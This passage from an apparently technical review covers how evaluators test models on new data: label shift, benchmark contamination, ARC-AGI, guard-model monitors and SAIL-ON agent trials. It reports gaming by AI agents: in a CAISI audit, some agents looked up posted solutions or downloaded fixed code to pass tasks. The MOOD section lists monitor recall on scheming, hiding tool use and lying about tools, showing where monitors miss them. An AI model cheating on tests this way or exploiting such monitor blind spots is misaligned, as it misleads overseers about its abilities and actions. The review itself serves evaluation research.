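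RLSbench tests changes in class proportions combined with changes in appearance. Garg, Erickson and colleagues took 14 datasets of images, text and tables, with 56 pairs of training and target sources that already differed in appearance. The class proportions barely differed within these pairs, so they resampled the target at four Dirichlet settings, from α = 10 to α = 0.5, and also kept an unaltered version. Two random draws for each of the five versions made 560 tests.

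The study compared 13 methods for adapting a model with unlabelled target inputs. Most of them often beat an unadapted model when the class proportions changed little or not at all. When the proportions changed more (α = 0.5), all the popular methods except Noisy Student did worse than the unadapted model. One likely reason is that many of them make the training and target inputs look alike to the network. If the training data are half dogs and half cats and the target is 90% dogs, matching the two overall forces the network to treat 40 dogs in every 100 target animals as cats.

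Two additions recovered much of the lost accuracy. The first balanced the classes during training, using the model's own predictions as labels for the target inputs. The second estimated the target class proportions and reweighted the final outputs to match. Together they often raised accuracy by 2 to 10 points under large shifts and changed it by less than half a point when the proportions stayed the same. No method was best in every case, and on text an unadapted model with reweighted outputs did best overall. The reweighting relies on estimators that assume a fixed P(x|y), so its success here is empirical and not guaranteed.

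RLSbench draws the class proportions independently of the change in appearance, but in an epidemic the two may be linked. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) studies an assumption that allows both to change. Under this assumption, the ratio of target to training probability is the product of two factors, one that depends only on the input and one that depends only on the label. The paper extends EM to this setting, including problems where the label is a number instead of a class.

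### Small classes, repeated inputs and extreme proportions

Resampling can't add information about a class with few examples. Suppose the test pool has 20 positive images, and the evaluator draws from them with replacement to fill half of a 1,000-image batch. Each image appears about 25 times. If the classifier is right on 18 of the 20, its measured recall is about 90%. The standard error is 6.7 points, based on 20 images, but treating the 500 copies as separate images gives 1.3. The evaluator can draw without replacement and accept a smaller batch, or calculate the uncertainty from the number of distinct images.

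Rare classes also make the confusion matrix unreliable. González and colleagues included training sets with only 2% positives or 2% negatives, and the confusion-matrix correction occasionally produced large errors on them. In 46 of its 100 worst results, the two rates in the denominator of the shortcut formula differed by less than 0.05.

Extreme proportions can also distort a comparison. The table gives the average error, in percentage points, in González and colleagues' pure label-shift test. Where a cell has two figures, they are for shifts in opposite directions.

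| Change in positive share | Plain count | Confusion-matrix correction | EM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| About 10 points | 4.7, 4.8 | 3.2, 3.4 | 1.5, 1.7 |
| About 50 points | 16.6, 16.7 | 8.6, 8.9 | 2.9, 2.4 |
| About 98 points | 73.7, 74.2 | 0.0, 2.0 | 0.1, 1.6 |

The confusion-matrix correction does better in the last row than in the one above it, probably because estimates below 0% or above 100% are moved to the nearest limit, and the true share in the last row's batches is exactly 0% or 100%. An average over the whole grid would include this advantage in the method's score. It would also exaggerate the plain count's error for someone who expects a change of 10 points.

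Some researchers avoid artificial proportions by splitting dated test data into periods and using the class proportions that occurred in each. González and colleagues point out that suitable datasets are rare and expensive, yield few test batches, and sometimes show little change in class proportions. A compromise is to resample within the range found in past records. If the share of positive cases at a clinic has varied between 5% and 15% over ten years, the evaluator can test that range closely, add a few batches at 30% or 50% to represent an outbreak, and report the two sets of results separately.

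## Testing models whose training data is vast or undisclosed

Holding out a class, a hospital or a year works only if the evaluator can confirm that the training data do not contain it. Evaluators can rarely confirm this for a large language model. Developers train these models on a large part of the public web, often with private and machine-generated text, and seldom publish the training data. An evaluator with full access would still have to rule out every document that reveals an answer, including translations, reworded copies and forum threads about the solution.

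Evaluators have five main ways to support a claim that test material is new:

| Method | What it can establish | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Search a published training corpus | Whether the corpus contains exact or close copies | Reworded or translated copies |
| Write new questions | The exact questions did not exist during training | Training on very similar questions |
| Use material dated after the training cutoff | Data collected before that date did not include the material | Older copies of the same content, or looking up the answer during the test |
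| Keep the test set private | Developers could not collect the tasks from public sources | Leaks through use, or heavy practice on the same format |
| Train one's own model on restricted data | The declared training set lacks the withheld material | Exposure in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training |

### Searching for copies

Searching the training data for test items requires an open corpus, such as OLMo's Dolma. Exact copies are easy to find. For near copies, a common measure is the number of short word sequences that two texts share, divided by the number that occur in either. *InfoSynth* (Garg, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses MinHash, a fast estimate of this overlap, to remove near-duplicates from a set of programming questions, and treats two questions as duplicates if their similarity is at least 0.75.

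Suppose a test asks for a program to "find the sum of all numbers in a list", and the corpus contains "find the sum of all numbers in an array". The two phrases contain nine distinct three-word sequences and share five of them, so their similarity is 5/9, or 0.56. A search with a threshold of 0.75 would miss this copy, although nearly the same program answers both. The rewording "Add up every value in an array" shares no three-word sequence with the test question. A lower threshold would catch more rewordings but would also flag unrelated questions that share stock phrases. Finding a copy therefore shows that a question has leaked, but a search that finds none is much weaker evidence that it hasn't.

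### New questions and recent material

Evaluators can also use new questions to check an old test. GSM8k is a widely used set of school mathematics problems. In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues wrote a new set of similar difficulty, GSM1k. Garg, Zhao and colleagues cite the result that language models' accuracy fell by up to 8% on the new set. Models may have memorized some of the old answers, or the new questions may be slightly harder than intended. If one model loses eight points and another of similar ability loses none, difficulty alone is unlikely to explain the drop.

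Evaluators can avoid writing their own questions by collecting material dated after a model's training cutoff, the date its developer stopped gathering data. They have to rely on the cutoff the developer states, and later fine-tuning may use more recent data. They also have to collect new material for each generation of models, because an exam from March 2026 is new to a model with a January 2026 cutoff but may be in the training data of a successor with a June cutoff.

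### Answers found during the test

Even when a question is absent from a model's training data, it may not test novelty if the model can look up the answer. In November 2025 the US government's AI evaluator, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published an audit of its own tests of AI agents, which are models that can run commands and use tools. CAISI used a language model to search the logs for agents that had solved tasks with information they were not supposed to have, and people confirmed each case of successful cheating. CAISI calls this "solution contamination" and notes that it can happen even when a benchmark is newer than the model.

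The Cybench benchmark consists of 40 tasks from past hacking competitions, in which the agent must find a secret string. Competitors posted solutions online after many of these competitions. CAISI found three cases in which OpenAI's GPT-5 solved a task by finding a solution or the string itself on the web, and one case in which the older model o3 did so. None of the other models it checked succeeded this way. In SWE-bench Verified, agents must fix old bugs in public software. In two of 498 tasks, o3 downloaded a newer version of the code and read the fix.

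The second finding could have raised o3's score by at most 0.4 percentage points. The effect on Cybench is harder to work out because CAISI did not run every task the same number of times. These counts are minimums because the search may have missed cases. They also come from models that are more than a year old, and the two models that found answers on Cybench were among the newer and more capable ones.

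Disconnecting the agent from the internet helps but is not enough. CAISI found that agents had discovered one Cybench answer in a configuration file accidentally left in the test environment. An evaluator therefore needs to remove solution files and later versions of the code before the test and check the logs afterwards.

### Private test sets

The ARC-AGI benchmarks show the uses and limits of private test sets. In the first two versions, each task has a different rule, which a system must work out from a few pairs of coloured grids. The rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the system must then apply it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes three sets of tasks for ARC-AGI-2. The public training tasks show the format. A "semi-private" set of 120 tasks is unpublished, but evaluators have sent it to commercial models through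 their developers' servers, so it could leak. Another 120 tasks are fully private.

To keep tasks fully private, the evaluator has to run the system offline. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry to the 2026 competition that ran offline, using an open model compressed to fit on four graphics processors. The strongest commercial models run only on their developers' servers, so in practice evaluators test them on the semi-private set.

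Evaluators can ask a developer not to store the tasks, but this may change the result. Land (2026), in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, reports a solver that scored 76.1% on public tasks and 72.9% on semi-private ones. The semi-private test used OpenAI's no-data-retention mode, which also switches off the model's tools. Land suggests the loss of tools as one cause of the gap, along with server failures and some real drop in performance on unseen tasks. The gap may also be due to chance, since the semi-private score alone, based on 120 tasks, has a standard error of about four points.

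### Practice on a known format

A gap between public and private scores can show that a system has memorized the public tasks, but not that developers trained it on huge numbers of similar tasks, because that would raise both scores.

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) explains how such training could work. A developer asks a model to invent tasks in the known format and solve them, checks the solutions automatically, trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers, and repeats. After millions of these tasks, most of the private tasks will be close to something the model has practised. Like the magnesium compounds described earlier, they will be absent from the training data but easy to reach by interpolation.

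The Foundation believes that something like this has happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether or not developers intended it. It cites a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think in which the prompt gave the grids as numbers, without naming the benchmark or saying which colour each number stood for. The model's reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC-AGI uses. This is good evidence that the model had learned from ARC-AGI material, but weak evidence that it was trained on millions of generated tasks, because it could have learned the colours from the original public tasks, which have been online since 2019.

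Even when developers know the format, a fully private set guarantees that a system did not memorize those particular tasks. That is enough to show that it can solve new tasks of a familiar kind. To test whether it can adapt to unfamiliar kinds, the Foundation recommends making private sets out-of-distribution relative to any public examples, but public tasks then become a poor guide for people building systems. According to ARC Prize, one entrant in its ARC-AGI-3 competition found that scores on the public games did not reliably predict the leaderboard score.

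### How ARC-AGI-3 aged

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaced the grid puzzles with turn-based games. The system sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and must discover the controls, the rules and the goal by taking actions. Its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. At launch, human testers could solve every game, while leading AI models scored under 1%.

The designers required each game to differ from existing video games and from the other games in the set. As a practical check, they asked whether one program could solve two games while being at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. If so, the games were probably too similar. This check doesn't depend on any model's features, but it is lenient. Suppose the shortest programs that solve two games have 400 and 600 lines. A program that solves both must have at least 600 lines, because it also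 solves the second game, but the check flags the pair only if 500 or fewer are enough. If every program is as short as possible, the check can flag a pair only when the two separate programs are equally long and one program of that length solves both games.

Scores rose quickly on the semi-private games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) gives results for two setups. In the standard setup, the model carries forward notes it selects. The adapted setup preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The figures for the later GPT-6.2 Astra are ARC Prize's, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

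| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Leading models at launch | Under 1% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The difference of about 30 points between the two setups in November shows how much the score depends on what the model can remember from one move to the next. It is not evidence for or against contamination, because both setups used the same model and training data. Reporting only one of the two scores would give a misleading picture of how well the model handles new games.

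The rise since March is harder to interpret, because better general reasoning, practice on similar games and leaked tasks could all have contributed. Two results suggest that leaks are not necessary for a high score. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 competition in December with 72.56%, and that all the winning systems can run offline. ARC Prize also observed that GPT-6 Astra wrote out the mechanics of unfamiliar games as logical rules and planned with them, using fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. A system that works out rules like this has not simply memorized the games, though it may have learned the skill by practising on other games.

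*Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) tests several agents on the 25 public games and warns that two of its models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, came out after the games were public. The researchers hid the benchmark's name and the games' identifiers, but a model could still recognize a game from its appearance or behaviour. The public games therefore cannot serve as held-out data for any model trained since March.

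An unpublished game stays usable for longer, but once scores are near 100%, the test can no longer show which model is better at learning new games, even if no task has leaked. The same has happened to ARC-AGI-2, where the best score on the private set rose from 24.03% in the 2025 competition to 91.25% in 2026.

### Restricting the training data

An evaluator can deliberately leave something out of a model's training data instead of searching for something that an existing model has never seen. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) does this for guard models, which read a conversation between a user and an AI assistant and estimate how likely it is to be unsafe. Existing guard models have trained on vast collections of known failures, and a newly discovered failure would stop being new once developers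 added it to the next model's training data.

The MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution) benchmark was released in May 2026. Its guard-model training set has 85,164 conversations. The researchers took prompts from a public collection, had a language model answer them with varying degrees of harmful intent, and used a second model to judge which conversations were safe. A second set has 533,620 examples for training general instruction-following. Anyone using the benchmark must build the monitor using only a pretrained model and these two datasets.

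The test sets contain seven kinds of misaligned behaviour absent from the training data. In four, the prompts are also unlike those in training. In the other three, only the assistant's response is unusual.

The researchers set each monitor's threshold to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations, or about 22 of 2,160. Recall is the share of misaligned conversations that score above that threshold. The table shows results for a guard model based on Gemma 2 9B, alone and with two OOD detectors, perplexity and Mahalanobis distance, both fitted to safe training conversations. The researchers chose the detectors' weight using only familiar data, so the withheld behaviours did not influence it.

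| Withheld behaviour | Test conversations | Guard model alone | With both detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complying with jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat safety training) | 583 | 46.3% | 70.0% |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | 1,458 | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Hiding the use of tools | 1,488 | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Writing insecure code | 1,998 | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Scheming (planning harm while avoiding detection) | 1,006 | 37.1% | 51.4% |
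| Extreme flattery | 2,203 | 49.9% | 59.9% |
| Trying to control the user | 1,499 | 82.7% | 89.7% |

Feng and colleagues report that average recall rose from 39% to 45%. That average includes an eighth test set of familiar unsafe conversations, on which recall was already about 91%. Recall on the seven withheld behaviours alone rose from 31.3% to 39.2%. The detectors helped a good deal with jailbreaks and scheming, but the monitor still missed nearly every case involving tools or insecure code.

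The withheld behaviours are all new relative to the training set, but some are similar to each other. Adding the conversations with hidden tool use to the training data raised the guard model's recall for lying about tools from 0.6% to 28.4%. Once one behaviour is in the training set, similar ones therefore no longer count as fully new.

### False alarms and the leakage audit

A monitor that flags everything unusual would do well on the seven misaligned sets, so MOOD also includes 500 safe conversations translated into Swahili. The guard model alone flagged none of them, but with Mahalanobis distance added, it flagged 98.4%. This is nearly perfect novelty detection, but because the conversations are safe, the flags are false alarms for someone looking for misalignment.

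Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the detector's fit set cut the false alarms to 7.6%, and average recall stayed at 44.8%. This shows that developers can correct a false alarm they already know about with a few examples. It doesn't show that the next harmless novelty, such as another language, would cause fewer false alarms, because Swahili was no longer new to the detector. Testing that would require a second harmless set, kept out of the fit set.

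To check that the training data lacked the withheld behaviours, Feng and colleagues wrote rules describing each one and had a language model apply them to samples of the training and test conversations. Between 92.8% and 100% of the test conversations matched the description of the behaviour they represented. In the guard-model training data, the match rate was 0.3% for extreme flattery, 2.9% for jailbreaks and 7.8% for controlling the user. They attribute most of the training matches to mistakes by the language model.

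That may be right, but 7.8% of the training set would be about 6,600 conversations, and if even a small share were true matches, the guard model would have trained on hundreds of examples. Controlling behaviour is also what the guard model detected best without any help. Some examples may have leaked, or such behaviour may simply resemble the harmful responses in the training set. People could find out by reading a sample of the matches, removing the real ones and retraining the guard model.

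### Exposure in pretraining

The restriction covers only the data that the researchers added. The guard models started from Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5, which had already been trained on web text that may include jailbreaks, insecure code and stories about scheming machines. Feng and colleagues accept this but argue that models learn which behaviours to treat as harmful mainly in later training, so leaving a behaviour out at that stage closely mimics an unforeseen failure in a real system.

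The low recall on several sets supports them to a degree. If the pretraining data included insecure code, this was not enough to make the models flag it. But the results cannot show how much pretraining contributed where recall was high. MOOD therefore supports a claim about behaviours missing from a monitor's safety training. Extending that claim to behaviours absent from all of a model's training data would require pretraining the model on a filtered corpus, which would cost far more.

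Once the benchmark is published, future pretrained models may learn from its test conversations. An evaluator can avoid this by using base models released before May 2026. A good result for a monitor built on such a model doesn't guarantee a good result for a commercial guard model with different training data.

### Novelty as distance between benchmarks

Some researchers try to measure how new a whole benchmark is. In January 2026, Garg, Zhao and colleagues proposed a score based on embeddings, lists of numbers that a language model assigns to texts so that similar texts get similar lists. They compute an embedding for every question in an old and a new benchmark, compress the lists to about ten numbers each, and estimate the KL divergence of the new distribution from the old one:

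novelty = (d/m) × Σ log(νᵢ / ρᵢ) + log(n / (m − 1))

Here n and m are the numbers of old and new questions, and d is the number of dimensions after compression. For each new question i, νᵢ is the distance to its k-th nearest old question, and ρᵢ is the distance to its k-th nearest other new question. The researchers use k = 4. The score is high when new questions are far from the old ones compared with their distance from each other.

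With 400 old questions and 401 new ones, the last term is zero. If every new question is 1.2 times as far from its neighbours among the old questions as from those among the new, the score in ten dimensions is 10 × log 1.2, or about 1.8. The same ratio in two dimensions would give 0.36. Because the score depends on the number of dimensions, it has no meaning alone, and the researchers use it only to compare datasets.

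Such comparisons agreed with what programmers would expect. Relative to MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, the harder LeetCode problems scored high for novelty and HumanEval, which resembles MBPP, scored low. The score also takes little compute, because nobody has to run the models under test, and it doesn't depend on their errors. A harder set of questions can still score lower for novelty. When the researchers had a model make MBPP's questions harder, most models' pass rates were 8% to 15% lower than on the originals. But the new set was less novel than one made with both easier and harder variants, because the harder questions clustered around fewer topics.

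Their main results rely on embeddings from one general-purpose text model, all-mpnet-base-v2. Other models they tried ranked the datasets in the same order, so the ranking probably doesn't depend on that choice. But embedding models may share weaknesses. Because they receive only the wording of a question, they could place "find the sum of an array" far from a story about a shopkeeper totalling the day's sales, even though the same program solves both.

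More importantly, the score compares a benchmark with another benchmark, not with a model's training data. Garg, Zhao and colleagues state that their work doesn't directly address making contamination-free benchmarks. Questions far from MBPP may still be common on the web. The score can even miss questions copied from the old benchmark. A copied question has an old neighbour at distance zero, but with k = 4 the formula uses only the fourth-nearest neighbour, so a few copies among hundreds of questions would barely change the result. An evaluator who reports this score still needs to search for copies separately.

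## Testing agents with unannounced changes to their environment

An evaluator can inspect every input before giving it to a classifier, but an agent, such as a game-playing program or a robot, partly determines what it encounters through its own actions. To test an agent on something new, evaluators therefore change its environment, for example by altering a rule partway through a series of games without announcing the change.

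Much of this work comes from SAIL-ON, a programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency. Its call for proposals, *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019), describes novel situations as those that "violate implicit or explicit assumptions about agents, the environment, or their interactions". It treats these assumptions as part of the agent's model of the world. Taken literally, this means novelty would depend on the agent under test, and an agent that assumes little would meet few novelties.

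### World, observation and agent

*A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues, 2021) separates the world state, the observation and the agent's internal state. The world state covers everything relevant to the task, including quantities the agent cannot sense. Sensors and data processing turn the world state into an observation, which is all the agent receives. The agent then updates its internal state and picks an action.

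A record of experience, E, lists every world state the agent has encountered. This record is external to the agent, so it doesn't matter what the agent remembers. A function D measures how dissimilar two world states are for the purposes of the task, and the evaluator sets a threshold δ. A world state w′ is a **world novelty** if

min over w in E of D(w, w′) > δ

In other words, w′ differs from every past state by more than δ. An **observation novelty** meets the same condition when D compares sensor readings. An **agent novelty** is an observation that the agent flags as new or cannot match to any state it knows.

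The threshold δ keeps trivial differences from counting as novel. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (Chadwick, Chao and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent whose model limits missile range to 50 km and which then encounters a missile that travels 51 km. If the record contains missiles with ranges up to 50 km and δ is 2 km, the 51 km missile is not novel, but a 55 km missile is.

The three kinds of novelty do not always occur together. A change that the sensors cannot detect is "imperceptible", and one that the agent fails to flag is "ignored". A familiar scene that looks new because of a transmission glitch is a "faux" novelty. An evaluator who records all three kinds can tell whether the sensors or the agent missed a change.

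A separate measure, **regret**, quantifies harm as the loss from the agent's action minus the loss from the best action in the same situation.

### New but harmless changes in CartPole

Boult and colleagues apply the framework to CartPole, a simulated cart with a pole attached. The agent pushes the cart left or right to keep the pole within 12° of vertical and the cart within a fixed stretch of track. It can observe the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity, but not gravity, the length of the pole or the strength of its own push.

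They measure the dissimilarity between two versions of this world by starting both from the same observed state, applying the same action and squaring the difference between the next observations. They average the result over many states. If a push changes the cart's velocity by 0.2 in one world and 0.3 in the other, and the other three observed numbers agree, the squared difference for that state is 0.01. Changing only the pole's starting angle gives a dissimilarity of zero, because the physics is the same.

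The actions come from a reference agent that plays almost perfectly in the original world. Boult and colleagues acknowledge that another reference agent could give different values. But if the evaluator chooses one reference agent in advance, the novelty labels stay the same whichever agent is tested.

They then tested near-optimal agents that still assumed the original physics. Reasonable changes to gravity, pole length or pushing force hardly affected performance. The agents failed only at extremes, where a push was too weak to counter gravity or so strong that it immediately tipped the pole out of bounds. A constant horizontal force on the cart affects which way the agent should push, and it did lower performance. The drop grew with the gap between the real force and the one the agent assumed.

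A moderately stronger push and the horizontal force are therefore both new, but only the horizontal force is harmful. An evaluator who looked only for drops in performance would miss the stronger push, just as a test of model scope leaves out new inputs that a classifier gets right.

A low score also does not always mean high regret. If the horizontal force exceeds the pushing force, the pole falls whatever the agent does. Even the best action then scores no better than the agent's, so regret is zero.

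### Novelty relative to the agent

Many researchers think novelty should depend on the agent. *NovelGym* (Goel, Wei and colleagues, 2024) calls it "intrinsically agent-relative", meaning that something is novel to an agent that has not experienced it or cannot derive it from what it knows. A flipped room layout is novel to a robot that assumes a fixed layout, but perhaps not to one that steers by measuring distances. *AI Autonomy* (2022) likewise treats novelty as specific to an agent's partial knowledge of the world. *NovelCraft* (2022) defines it as a considerable difference from the agent's model, and *RAPid-Learn* (2022) as something the agent cannot derive by reasoning or from experience.

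An external record of experience accommodates much of this view because agents with different histories have different records, so a tiger can be new to one agent and familiar to another. The framework also accounts for sensors, so the flipped room can be a world novelty for both robots but an observation novelty for only one.

The external record does not show what an agent can derive. Suppose two agents have only ever played with two dice, and only one can work out the odds for three. A third die is new only to the weaker agent under the agent-relative definition, but new to both under the external record. The external record is better for a test because working out the odds is part of the ability the evaluator wants to measure.

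*NovelGym* illustrates the problem. The researchers tested four agents on five changes to a grid world where the task is to craft a pogo stick. One change added a chest containing all the ingredients. Two of the agents follow a plan and start learning only when a step fails. The chest caused no step to fail, so they never reacted to it, and the researchers left both agents' results blank, reasoning that the chest was not a novelty for them. Yet these agents had never encountered the chest, so it seems to meet the paper's own definition of novelty. An evaluator using an external record would have counted the chest as new and reported that both agents missed a shortcut.

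Goel and colleagues are more convincing when they recommend comparing an adaptive agent with a non-adaptive one of similar abilities, so that the benefit of better sensors isn't mistaken for better adaptation. They also agree that novelty need not matter to the task. For example, the height of a lamp can be new to a robot vacuum cleaner but irrelevant to cleaning.

An evaluator can realistically have a complete record of an agent's training if the agent was trained only in a simulator, but agents built on large language models again raise the problem of undisclosed training data.

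### The SAIL-ON protocol

DARPA's SAIL-ON program ran from 2019 to 2023. Holder, Langley and colleagues (2025) explain in *Introduction to open-world AI* that researchers had often designed the tests for their own agents, so the changes were not truly unexpected. DARPA therefore selected ten teams to build agents and six to evaluate them, with a firewall between the two groups. It also required each agent to work in several domains, including Monopoly, Minecraft, Angry Birds, CartPole and image recognition.

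The programme sorted changes into eight types, shown here with examples from chess:

| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| Objects | The board has more columns |
| Agents | The opponent uses a new opening strategy |
| Actions | The opponent takes longer over each move |
| Relations | Rooks and bishops swap starting positions |
| Interactions | Capturing a piece also removes the capturing player's piece |
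| Environment | All pieces move forward one square every three turns |
| Goals | A win requires capturing one piece of each type |
| Events | Captured pieces return after a delay |

*A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments* (2023) formally defines these types. It defines agent-level changes in the same way as object-level changes, except that agent-level changes involve entities that can perform actions.

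The evaluators used a simulator called GNOME for Monopoly. *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (Kejriwal and Thomas, 2025) gives an example of how much the details of a change can matter. A player must own every property of a colour before building on any of them, and Boardwalk shares its colour only with Park Place. If Boardwalk gets a colour of its own, its owner can build there immediately, so a good player would try to buy it. If both properties get the same new colour, the game is essentially unchanged.

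Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues (2021), in *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties*, describe the trials from the developers' perspective. Their agent played 100 games per trial against three fixed opponents. The evaluators introduced one change in one game and kept it for the rest of the trial. They did not tell the developers which changes were possible.

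SAIL-ON agents had to adapt during play, without going offline to retrain, and signal when they detected a change. The protocol relied on developers' good faith, because an agent could also detect a change from an accidental clue in the software. Kejriwal and Thomas write that developers were expected not to exploit such clues.

### Measuring detection and recovery

The retrospective by Holder and colleagues defines the main measures:

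| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Correctly detected trials (CDT) | Share of trials in which the agent reports a change after it occurs and never before |
| False positives (FP) | Share of trials with at least one report before the change |
| Detection delay (FN-CDT) | Average number of games until detection, over correctly detected trials only |
| Novelty reaction performance (NRP) | Agent's performance after the change / baseline's performance before it |
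| Performance task improvement (PTI) | Agent's performance after the change / (agent's + baseline's performance after it) |

The baseline is a strong agent with no means of adapting. Evaluators can calculate the last two measures over all the games played after the change, or over only the first or last 10% of them, to show how quickly the agent recovers.

Suppose a change arrives in game 31 of each of five trials. The agent first reports a change in games 34, 41, 20 and 36 of the first four trials, respectively, and never reports one in the fifth. CDT is 3/5 and FP is 1/5. *NovPhy* (Gamage, Pinto et al., 2023) includes the game of detection in the delay, so the delays are 4, 11 and 6 games, or 7 on average. The missed change doesn't count towards this average, so an agent that notices only obvious changes can have the shortest average delay.

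Suppose the agent wins 60% of games after the change, while the baseline wins 50% before it and 30% after. NRP is 60/50 = 1.2 and PTI is 60/(60 + 30) = 0.67. Neither measure uses the agent's own earlier performance, so an agent that fell from 80% to 60% would still have an NRP above 1. Evaluators should also report each agent's win rate before and after the change.

### What the trials found

Gopalakrishnan and colleagues report these results for their Monopoly agent, alongside the best competing result. "Class" changes add new kinds of object or action, "attribute" changes alter values such as rents, and "representation" changes alter the positions or colour groups of properties.

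| Change | Correctly detected: agent | Correctly detected: best competitor | Games won: agent | Games won: best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 76.5% | 63.6% |
| Class, easy | 40.0% | 20.0% | 71.1% | 58.4% |
| Class, medium | 46.7% | 20.0% | 64.9% | 61.9% |
| Class, hard | 48.0% | 24.0% | 28.9% | 43.2% |
| Attribute, easy | 90.3% | 80.0% | 70.5% | 62.3% |
| Attribute, medium | 90.0% | 90.0% | 94.4% | 68.5% |
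| Attribute, hard | 75.0% | 20.0% | 61.5% | 46.2% |
| Representation, easy | 52.0% | 3.3% | 75.0% | 58.4% |
| Representation, medium | 32.0% | 13.3% | 78.1% | 50.9% |
| Representation, hard | 32.0% | 20.0% | 81.6% | 67.7% |

The agent did best in every row except hard class changes, where its win rate fell to 28.9%, little more than the 25% expected for each of four equal players. Its detection rate was a poor predictor of its win rate. The agent detected 48% of the hard class changes and lost most of those games, but it detected only 32% of the hard representation changes and won more often than in the standard game. Because the evaluators kept the changes secret, the developers could not examine which ones caused the losses.

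Holder and colleagues also found across the programme that performance after a change did not directly depend on detecting it accurately. Some agents coped without adapting, because their methods did not rely on the details that changed. Being able to describe a change did not significantly help agents adapt to it either. These agents are several years old, so the results are better evidence about how to design such tests than about what current AI agents can do.

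A test of recognizing people's activities from home sensors also separates detecting a change from adapting to it. In *Detecting and Reacting to Smart Home Novelties*, Holder, Eaves and colleagues (2025) observe that changes that are harder to adapt to tend to be easier to detect, because they cause a larger drop in performance. Switching on extra sensors alters the data noticeably, but an agent that keeps using its old model loses no accuracy.

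### Selecting changes by a baseline's score

Evaluators may discard harmless changes because they seem uninteresting. Bercasio, Wong and Dannenhauer (2023), in *Human in the Loop Novelty Generation*, use software to propose changes, then have a person choose some and test their "viability". For Monopoly, they measured how much each change affected the wins of a baseline agent that normally won 69% of games. Giving every player $1,000 for passing Go cut the agent's wins by about a fifth, which counted as high viability. Taking $500 from every player instead raised its wins by 4% to 5%, which counted as medium. The researchers suggest revising or discarding changes that have no significant effect.

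This selection would remove changes like the stronger push in CartPole, which an evaluator needs to check whether an agent detects harmless novelty or overreacts to it. It also biases comparisons, much as adversarial filtering does. Suppose a baseline agent and a rival each win 50% of games. One change cuts the baseline's win rate to 20% and leaves the rival's at 50%, and another does the reverse. Over both changes the agents perform equally, with a PTI of 0.5. If the evaluator keeps only the change that affects the baseline, the rival's PTI rises to 50/(50 + 20), or 0.71.

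Gamage and colleagues instead choose changes by how they affect the task's solution. In their Angry Birds tests, every change means that the task needs a different solution from the normal version, so success shows that the agent can cope with the change. They acknowledge that this makes detection trivial, because an agent only has to notice that its old solution no longer works. They suggest testing detection separately, on tasks whose solution stays the same.

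Difficulty levels need checking too. Chadwick and colleagues propose drawing "easy" missile ranges from a bell curve centred on 50 km. If the agent knows missiles with ranges up to 50 km, about half of these draws would not be new to it.

### Predictable evaluators and closed generators

Developers can guess what kinds of change to expect even when the individual changes are secret. DARPA asked for changes that developers could not easily predict, and preferred unpredictable generators to long lists of prepared situations. But Kejriwal and Thomas describe a public example generator alongside the hidden one, and evaluators periodically released some of the changes they had used. From these examples, a developer could reasonably expect altered dice, rents and colours.

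Gopalakrishnan and colleagues built their agent to track rents and the number, faces and bias of the dice. It detected 75% to 90% of attribute changes but only 32% to 52% of other changes. This fits the idea that developers prepare for the changes they can imagine, though the agent could read some attributes directly from the simulator, which made changes to them easier to detect.

People who design changes may fixate on new objects and neglect changes to actions or events, which would make their changes predictable. Bercasio and colleagues hope to reduce this predictability with software that generates changes from a formal description of the game. But a person still writes the description and picks from the proposals, so human habits can influence both steps.

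Boult and colleagues raise the more basic objection that a fixed set of worlds and transformations is itself a closed world. Kejriwal and Thomas used a library of about 45 to 50 changes. Combining 50 changes in pairs gives 1,225 tests, but an agent that had practised all 50 would already know both changes in every test. Generating unlimited tasks doesn't solve this either. The generator in *NovPhy* can produce any number of tasks, but they are all based on the same eight changes.

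A test from such a generator can still be new to an agent whose developers don't know its contents. The results support claims about the kinds of change the generator can make, and the test becomes less useful as developers learn what those kinds are. Secrecy protects the test, but Holder and colleagues note that it makes results hard for reviewers to verify. The evaluators in the smart-home study withheld their descriptions of the changes until the evaluation was over. Publishing the changes then lets others check the results, but the evaluators need new ones for the next round. A stronger test would use a type of change that appeared in no earlier round or public example and was designed by people who did not build the generator.

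## Scoring the test and comparing methods

After a test, each input has a novelty score and a label marking it as familiar or new. Several measures each reduce these scores and labels to a single number, and which of two detectors is better can depend on the measure.

### What each measure answers

AUROC covers every threshold, but a user has to pick one. Other measures come closer to that situation.

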